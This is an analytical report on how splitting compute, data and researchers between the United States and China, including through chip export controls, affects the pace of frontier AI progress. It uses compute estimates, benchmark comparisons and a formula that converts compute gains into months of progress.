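# How dividing compute, data and researchers between rival countries affects the pace of frontier AI

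## What is divided, and what it would mean for progress to be slower

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. Both countries' companies need advanced chips, large amounts of data, and skilled researchers, and governments and firms have partly divided these resources between the two countries. The US government restricts the sale to China of the most advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Laboratories in both countries keep their best methods secret, and restrictions on data and movement keep some information and people from leaving. But scientific papers still cross the border, as do open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and adapt them.

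If American and Chinese laboratories shared all their chips, data, methods and researchers, Chinese laboratories would gain at once because they would have the American models. It is less clear how much sooner the next leading model would arrive. American laboratories already have more chips and stronger models, so the answer depends on how much they would gain from China's resources.

### How a frontier model comes about

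A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across a large part of the public internet, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each error. In post-training, the developers train the network further on worked examples and on tasks whose results they can check, such as writing computer programs that must run. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

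Compute means the chips that train, test and run AI models, or the number of calculations those chips perform. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train one model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Laboratories also use compute to run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a shortage of compute as a handicap in all three activities, though one that a laboratory can partly offset by using its chips more efficiently.

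Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a model can reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency gained from these improvements.

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

By this measure, a laboratory that doubles its training compute makes the same gain as one that finds a method twice as efficient. Gains from efficiency can be large. Epoch AI estimates that R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a fifth of GPT-4's total. Yet R1 scores 139 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. Just matching GPT-4's score with a fifth of the compute would have required a fivefold gain in efficiency, and R1 scored well above GPT-4. The comparison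 somewhat overstates the gain from training methods, because R1 also reasons at length before it answers, which uses extra compute every time it runs.

### Pace, gap and total output

The frontier is the most capable AI model existing anywhere at a given time. Its pace is how soon the best model anywhere reaches a given level of capability. As a rough gauge, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Pace is different from the gap, which is the number of months by which one country's best model trails the other's, and from the total world output of AI research, which includes everything that laboratories and universities produce, whether or not it ends up in a leading model.

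The gap between two countries and the date when the world first reaches a given capability can change independently. In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory is due to reach some level of capability in January 2027, and a Chinese laboratory seven months later, in August. If a new chip rule delays only the Chinese laboratory by five months, the gap grows to twelve months, but the world still gets its first model of that level in January. If instead a shortage of memory chips delays both laboratories by three months, the gap stays at seven months, but the first model arrives in April.

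Events in late 2026 resemble the first half of that example. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese firms, and the Beijing company Z.ai reportedly delayed its planned releases because it lacked advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These events are evidence about the gap, but they give no reason to think that OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model will come later, unless those companies were relying on something Z.ai would have published.

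Total output can differ from both. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index showing that Chinese publications drew 20.6% of the world's AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American publications. Yet according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

A wider gap could still slow the frontier by making a deliberate slowdown politically easier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, who quotes him, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian concludes from their policies that the answer seems to be "the larger, the better".

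### Rival and non-rival inputs

Economists call a chip or a researcher's working day a rival input, because only one project can use it at a time. An idea, a dataset or a file of model parameters is a non-rival input, because people can copy it and everyone can use it at once.

The distinction matters because sharing works differently for each kind. In another invented example, two laboratories have 80 and 20 units of chips. A merger gives the joint project 100 units, a quarter more than the larger laboratory had alone, but the smaller one can no longer use its 20 for its own work. Suppose also that each laboratory has found 100 useful improvements in method, 60 of them the same. Sharing leaves both with 140, and neither gives anything up. It also ends the duplicated work that led both to the same 60 discoveries. But if the smaller laboratory already publishes everything it finds, the larger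 one already has all 140, and a merger would bring it chips and people but no new ideas.

### Level effects and rate effects

A barrier can push the frontier back once, or it can slow the frontier's advance for as long as the barrier lasts. The first is a level effect and the second a rate effect. If capability K rises in a straight line from a starting level K₀ at g points a year, then after t years:

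- with no barrier, K = K₀ + g·t
- with a level effect that costs a delay of d years, K = K₀ + g·(t − d)
- with a rate effect that removes a share s of the growth, K = K₀ + (1 − s)·g·t

If g is 14 ECI points a year, a one-off delay of three months leaves the frontier 3.5 points lower than it would have been from then on, and each new level arrives three months late. A 10% cut in the rate has a smaller effect at first, but the delay grows. The frontier reaches the level due after one year about 1.3 months late, and the level due after five years 6.7 months late. After 30 months the frontier is equally far behind in both cases, and from then on the rate cut leaves it further behind. Losing a fixed stock of chips or a particular set of results would tend to cause a one-off delay, while a permanently thinner flow of new ideas could lower the rate. An estimate that the division sets progress back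 by three months is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the delay is one-off or comes from a lower rate.

### Three cases to compare

Present division is the situation in 2026, in which the United States restricts chip exports and the two countries' laboratories work separately, but papers, open-weight models and some people still cross the border. The other two cases are hypothetical. Under complete separation, no chips, people, data, models or ideas cross. Under pooling, both countries' resources go to one project, or to several projects that share everything.

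The present division slows progress by the difference between the current pace and the pace if the countries pooled their resources. Further barriers could slow it by as much as the difference between the current pace and the pace under complete separation. These differences need not be similar in size. For instance, if most useful ideas already cross between the countries, pooling would add few, but complete separation would remove many.

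Firms divide resources as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each control their own chips and guard their own methods, and Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another. The gap between two American firms can be larger than the gap between the countries. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found Google behind the leading Chinese companies on one widely used index. Pooling resources across the two countries would also combine firms within each country, and American firms could get part of that benefit by merging with each other. Any estimate of how much the border itself slows progress has to exclude that part.

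### Where the two countries' models stand

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This second figure is relevant to the US–China gap because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, but it doesn't measure that gap directly, since some leading Chinese models are closed.

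Epoch's scores also show how the gap changes between releases. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145. The American frontier had passed that score between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144, late March) and OpenAI's o3 (147, mid-April), so the gap was three to four months. The leading Chinese models that autumn and in December still scored about 145, so by December the gap had grown to roughly eight months. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is equivalent to two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

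Several evaluators have since used the same method on individual Chinese models, asking how long ago an American model first performed as well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. scaling01 dated Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. Barry compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the best closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch.

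| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own suite, partly non-public | about 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | tests that DeepSeek chose to report | about 2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite, all fields | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | cyber tasks only | about 4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, the analyst's own preliminary estimate | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
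| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Changing the tests can change the estimated lag for the same model by a factor of three or four. All these figures also look backward. Looking ahead, scaling01 forecasts when a Chinese model will reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026. The trend line for Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months later, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

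Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a difference that sounds far smaller. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. Rogelberg reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points.

The percentage itself means little because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would turn 2.7% into 1.6% without changing any prediction about which answer people prefer. By the standard chess formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, while a lead of 300 would mean about 85 times in 100. So the gap has narrowed, at least in voters' preferences.

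A gap on Arena does not translate into months, and people who vote on pairs of chat answers to everyday questions will seldom see what separates the leading models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, at 96%. But on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, which led on Arena by 39 points, scored about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on a similar scale, giving it about three times the odds of solving a given task.

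Scores on well-known public benchmarks also converge because many laboratories buy training data aimed at the tests on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is designed for the models of its day. Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models therefore vary across leaderboards. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 47 and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the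 world on that index in July to ninth by September as newer American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

All the estimates in months share one more limitation. They date a model by its public release or launch, and laboratories use their models before that. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the same version. Claude Fable 5, the model of similar strength that the public could use, came out only in June. If American laboratories hold a model for a months before release and Chinese laboratories for b months, then

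true gap = measured gap + (a − b)

If a is one and a half months and b is zero, a measured gap of seven months becomes eight and a half. scaling01 suspects that a exceeds b because American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, but Chinese laboratories' internal dates are mostly unknown. Release delays affect the measured pace of the frontier less. A constant delay makes every leading model look equally late, so the measured pace is wrong only when the delay lengthens or shortens.

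## Compute: how much the division of chips holds back the largest project

A single project produces the world's best model, so when that model arrives depends on the chips the project can use. Chips in a rival's data centre don't help, whether the rival is foreign or domestic. To estimate how much dividing chips between countries slows the frontier, we need to know how much larger the biggest project would be with the other country's chips, and how many months of progress the extra size would add.

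### Why a national total says little about one model

Analysts count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many calculations per second. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running, assuming installation takes three months. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running compute, and the five best-equipped American laboratories together probably used less than half. Much of the rest likely went to recommendation feeds, image generation and smaller developers' language models.

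A laboratory also does not put all its own chips into one model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research took a larger share in 2024, and most of that year's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A country with far fewer chips can still train a strong model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products at once, try out new ones cheaply or supply a large market. By this reasoning, a shortage of chips first limits how many Chinese firms can compete at the frontier and how many users they can serve, and only later limits the quality of their best model.

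RAND went on to predict that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but in December they were still about eight months behind on the ECI. The shortage of chips may have held back China's best models more than RAND expected, though the prediction could have failed for other reasons. RAND also warned that export controls might have a larger effect as training runs grew to need hundreds of thousands of chips.

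### Chips by laboratory and by country

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five American laboratories was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
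| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest. The medians add up to 6.1 million, three and a half times OpenAI's median.

No comparable table exists for Chinese laboratories, so estimates for China mostly cover the whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled, made at home or could use remotely, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article reaches the same total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the second total comes from estimating that this work needs only 558,000 H100-equivalents and assuming that 20%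 of the country's chips are working at any moment. The plausible range for that share is 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. This is somewhat lower than ChinaTalk's figure, but ChinaTalk includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and Epoch AI does not.

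### Five times or sixteen times

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute differ by a factor of about three. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States has five times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces podcasts on AI, estimates that it has 16 times as much.

The figures differ partly because the lower one describes the stock of chips in 2024, and the American share has grown since. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Since 2022, China has received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

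| What the estimate counts | US share | China's share | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 | AI Futures Project |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 | Epoch AI |
| Total compute, as of early 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6 | RAND |
| Compute supplied since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |

Even the newest national ratio is less than half of 16. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the figure of 16 to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. The gap probably arises because the institute compared only the chips that leading developers can use to build models, leaving out those that run social-media feeds or surveillance systems. This is unconfirmed, because Heffernan doesn't specify which developers the institute counted.

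The two ratios can both be right, as AI Futures Project's own figures show. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, a ratio of about 15 to 1, when the ratio between their countries was 5 to 1. Spending on compute shows a similarly large gap between companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. For the pace of the frontier, the ratio between laboratories matters if an American laboratory merges with a Chinese one, and the national ratio matters if the governments combine all their countries' compute.

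### Converting compute into months

Extra compute brings the frontier forward by however long the leading project would have needed to grow to the same size alone. Suppose the project starts with compute C₀ and multiplies it by g each year. After t years it has C₀·gᵗ. A pooled project that begins with k times as much has k·C₀·gᵗ. If the original project reaches that amount τ years later, then

C₀ · g^(t + τ) = k · C₀ · g^t

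Cancelling the common terms leaves g^τ = k, so τ = ln(k) / ln(g), or in months:

**months gained = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)**

The table shows this calculation for four mergers. In the first column of results, g is 5, a round figure for yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. In the second, g is 15, assuming methods also become three times as efficient each year.

| Who joins the largest project | k | Compute alone (g = 5) | Effective compute (g = 15) |
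|---|---|---|---|
| A rival with one sixteenth of its compute | 1.06 | about 2 weeks | about 8 days |
| A rival with one fifth | 1.2 | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| An equal rival | 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| The other large American projects | 4.5 | 11 months | 7 months |

The compute-alone column measures how much sooner a training run of a given size could happen. The effective-compute column measures how much sooner a model could reach a given capability, so it is the relevant one for the pace of the frontier. Its figures are smaller because a project that stays on its own can catch up both by adding chips and by finding better methods.

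The gain in either column is a one-time increase unless the larger project also grows faster afterwards. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month gain is about 3.6 points and an eight-day gain is about 0.3 points, which is far less than the margin of error on a single model's score.

Because the formula is logarithmic, each extra month of progress takes more compute than the last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the converse point that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect. By the formula, losing half would set them back about three months at g = 15.

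### Whether the growth rates hold up

According to current sources, compute at the leading laboratories grows slightly less than fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, so these rates imply four- to fivefold growth in compute. If g were 4, every figure in the compute-alone column would be 16% higher.

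The world's total compute grows more slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts it at 2.6 times for the latest year. The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world triples its own, would hold about 80% after five years. Growth at the frontier would then have to slow towards the world's rate. At g = 2.6, an equal rival's chips would be worth almost nine months of compute growth instead of five, so dividing chips would delay the largest project more than it does now.

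The threefold yearly improvement in methods is the least certain number in the calculation, but one outside estimate supports it. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress converted the sixteenfold advantage in training compute into a lead of about 13 months, before allowing for what Chinese laboratories learn from American models. The formula gives 12 months at g = 15 and 21 months at g = 5. The institute also appears to have used a logarithmic scale. According to 80,000 Hours, it found that training on American models' answers closes about half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A fourfold increase closes half of a sixteenfold gap on a logarithmic scale, because 4 is the square root of 16.

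### What China's chips would add

A first estimate uses the newest national shares of compute. If one project already had all the American chips, adding China's would raise its share of the world's compute from 72% to 82%, so k would be 1.14. That increase equals about a month of compute growth, or two and a half weeks of progress in capability.

The gain looks much larger if OpenAI alone receives every Chinese chip, but most of it comes from concentrating chips in one project and little from removing the border. Adding 2.8 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI's 1.74 million gives k = 2.6, worth four months at g = 15. The 2.8 million includes chips that now serve Chinese users and some rented chips that Western cloud companies already own. OpenAI would gain more by taking over the compute of the other four American laboratories, which would give k = 3.5 and a gain of five and a half months.

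A merger between counterparts adds less. If OpenAI joined a Chinese laboratory with one sixteenth of its compute, the frontier would advance by about eight days. Between counterparts, then, the division of chips between the two countries delays the frontier by between one week and one month. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will grow to 15% by 2031, against slightly under 70% for the United States. That would bring k to about 1.2 and the gain to the top of this range.

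All of these figures depend on the assumptions that the world makes the same number of chips with or without export rules, and that the pooled project can use every chip as well as the leading laboratory uses its own. They also leave out any effect of extra compute on the search for better methods.

### Epoch AI's study of an American national project

In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run such a programme could carry out. It assumes that the US government would pool private AI compute and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, which would now come to $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

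For their first estimate, they took three years of spending at the Apollo share, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chip performance for the same price would improve by 30% a year. Running all of that hardware for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The second calculation starts from chip sales. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's revenue and took the American share, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of the largest model at the time. Earlier work at Epoch AI had expected a run of roughly this size around 2030, so the project would reach that scale about two years earlier than forecast.

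If the government merged the existing projects and changed nothing else, that would account for about one of those years. The largest project would have four to five times as much compute, which the formula converts to 10 to 12 months at g = 5. Much of the second year comes from using nearly all the hardware for a single run, which no laboratory does because it also has experiments to run and customers to serve. Extra money doesn't explain all of the second year, because Berg and Ho note that the Apollo-sized budget matches what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's chips.

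Both figures refer to the size of training runs. Measured by capability, with methods improving threefold a year, the two years shrink to about 14 months and the year from consolidation to about seven months.

Berg and Ho see testing as one obstacle to scaling up quickly. Before a large run, developers do a series of smaller ones to find out what breaks, and each has to finish before the next can begin. A project that jumped in scale by a factor of 1,000 would have to compress or skip some of those steps. They suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. They also warn that heavy demand could push up the price of chips, and that a crisis that might prompt a national project, such as a war over Taiwan, could cut off the supply.

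### How the study's projections have fared

Companies have since spent more than the study assumed, even without a national project. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, more than three times the Apollo-sized budget.

The United States is also ahead of the study's timeline on chips. It had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 72% of the 20 million sold by then. At growth of 2.6 times a year, it would pass 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year before the study's date. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, which make up over 60% of the world's AI compute according to Stanford HAI. Counting only those chips, the United States would pass 27 million in early 2027, still well before the study's date.

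Power looks like a tighter limit than the study suggested. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and argued that planned gas plants could supply it. That is less than 0.3 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.74 million, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient in each of the next two years, as Berg and Ho assume, 27 million would need about 15 gigawatts. That much power would be considerably harder to find in one place, though a project could spread the run over several sites.

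The gain from consolidation has probably shrunk. Merging the five laboratories at the end of 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by 3.5, compared with four to five in the study. This reduces the compute gain from about 11 months to nine. A government could get more by also taking chips from advertising, recommendation feeds and cloud customers, but that would disrupt those businesses. Merging the American projects would still bring much more compute to the frontier than adding China's.

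### China's route through concentration

AI Futures Project uses the same distinction between national totals and single projects to argue that China could stay close to the United States with a fifth of its chips. In its scenario, China begins to concentrate compute in 2026 and gathers two-thirds of its chips, 10% of the world's total, into one national effort. American compute stays scattered, and the largest American project has 15% to 20% of the world's compute. That project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, although the United States has five times as much overall. At g = 5, the formula gives a lag of three to five months, close to the three to six months in the scenario.

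The argument still holds with newer figures. Two-thirds of China's present 10% share of world compute would be about 7%, compared with 10% to 15% for OpenAI. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But American laboratories have been quadrupling their compute, so a Chinese project that took a year or two to assemble would have far less compute than the leader by the time it was ready. It would also have to take chips from companies that now compete with each other. 80,000 Hours says the Chinese industry still consists of large technology groups, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups.

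A concentrated Chinese project would bring the frontier forward only if it overtook the best American model or pushed American companies to move faster.

### Whether one training run could use chips in both countries

Adding the two countries' chips together assumes that all the chips can train the same model. In standard multi-site training, each site holds a copy of the model and processes different data. The sites then combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step.

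Distance alone is a small obstacle, since light takes only about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The volume of data is a more serious one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 5.6 terabytes. A dedicated link that carries a trillion bits a second would take 45 seconds to send it. Doing so at every step would add 52 days over 100,000 training steps. Exchanging corrections every 50 steps would add only about a day, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which could make training less efficient.

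Ordinary international connections are much slower. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each.

In December 2025, China opened a fast domestic network that lets data centres in 40 cities, spread across about 2,000 kilometres, work together. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre, but Introl is a vendor and cites no independent test on a frontier model. A link across the Pacific would be about five times as long, and two rival governments would have to agree to run it.

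Differences in hardware make a shared run harder still. Training software for Nvidia's chips relies on its CUDA platform, while Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek is having to port its software libraries from CUDA to CANN. The newest network linking Huawei's chips also has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. In a run where every site must finish a step before the next step starts, engineers would have to give the slower chips less work or leave the faster ones idle.

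Chinese chips can handle large training runs by themselves, if company claims are accurate. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. That would show that a uniform Chinese cluster works, but joining one to an American cluster is much harder. Incompatible chips would also affect only part of China's compute, since 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027.

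A pooled project could avoid most of these difficulties by giving each country different work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, accounts for much of post-training. Distant data centres can generate those attempts and send back mainly text and scores, and they need to receive only occasional updates to their copy of the model. They can also run separate experiments or answer users' questions.

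Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and its cost at $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even a perfect connection between the two sites would bring a training run at Colossus 2 forward by only about two weeks. If Horinger answered users' questions for OpenAI instead, it could take over roughly a tenth of the work that OpenAI's own chips were doing for users at the end of 2025, freeing those chips for research.

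## Export controls: whether they shrink the world's supply of chips or move it

The compute estimates so far assume that the world makes the same number of chips whether or not the United States restricts exports to China. If so, a chip that a Chinese laboratory can't buy goes to someone else, perhaps an American laboratory that is already ahead. Export controls would then slow China and slightly speed up the frontier. Over a longer period, they could slow everyone if American chipmakers lose money they would have spent on research, or if China has to repeat work others have already done.

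### The rules up to late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, imposed broad controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on more manufacturing equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip (listed in the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

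These rules clearly covered chips sold to Chinese companies, but it was unclear whether they covered computing time rented to them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in The National Law Review, explains that the 2023 rule barred exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting counted. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips, and Chinese firms rented them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity in contracts of five to seven years, and that such deals were legal even for data centres inside the United States. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have placed some limits on renting, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect.

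In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200, which is two generations older than the company's newest chip, Rubin, and on similar processors such as AMD's MI325X. It began to consider sales to China case by case. China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers, outside laboratories had to test them in the United States, and the US government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

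Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed. The rule also applies when a Chinese firm pays a foreign company to train a model for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

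### The diversion argument

The argument that controls speed up the frontier has four premises.

1. In the short run, the world's output of advanced chips is the same whether or not China can buy them.
2. Other customers buy the chips that Chinese firms would have used.
3. Enough of those chips reach the leading laboratories.
4. Losing Chinese customers doesn't reduce chipmakers' later output.

Even if all four hold, the gain is small. Suppose that without controls China would have 20% of the world's compute instead of 10%, and that the extra would all come from the American share, lowering it from 72% to 62%. The controls then give American companies 16% more compute than they would otherwise have. If the leading laboratory gets the same increase, the conversion formula gives a gain of about three weeks of progress, assuming effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If the controls keep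 diverting the same share of the chips each year, the gain stays at about three weeks.

Lifting the controls is therefore very different from pooling, which would let the leading project use China's chips. Without the controls, Chinese firms could bid for chips that the leading project now gets.

### Whether supply is fixed

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which a packaging plant joins to the processor, and a data centre needs enough power to run the finished chip. The scarcest of these limits how much compute the world can add. New factories and power plants take years to build, so extra demand from China mostly raises prices at first.

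Rental prices suggest that supply was tight in 2026. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index showing that renting an Nvidia B300, a chip from the generation before Rubin, cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.19 a year later. Nvidia also had more orders than it could fill. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the backlog was large enough that the rental rule would not reduce the company's revenue.

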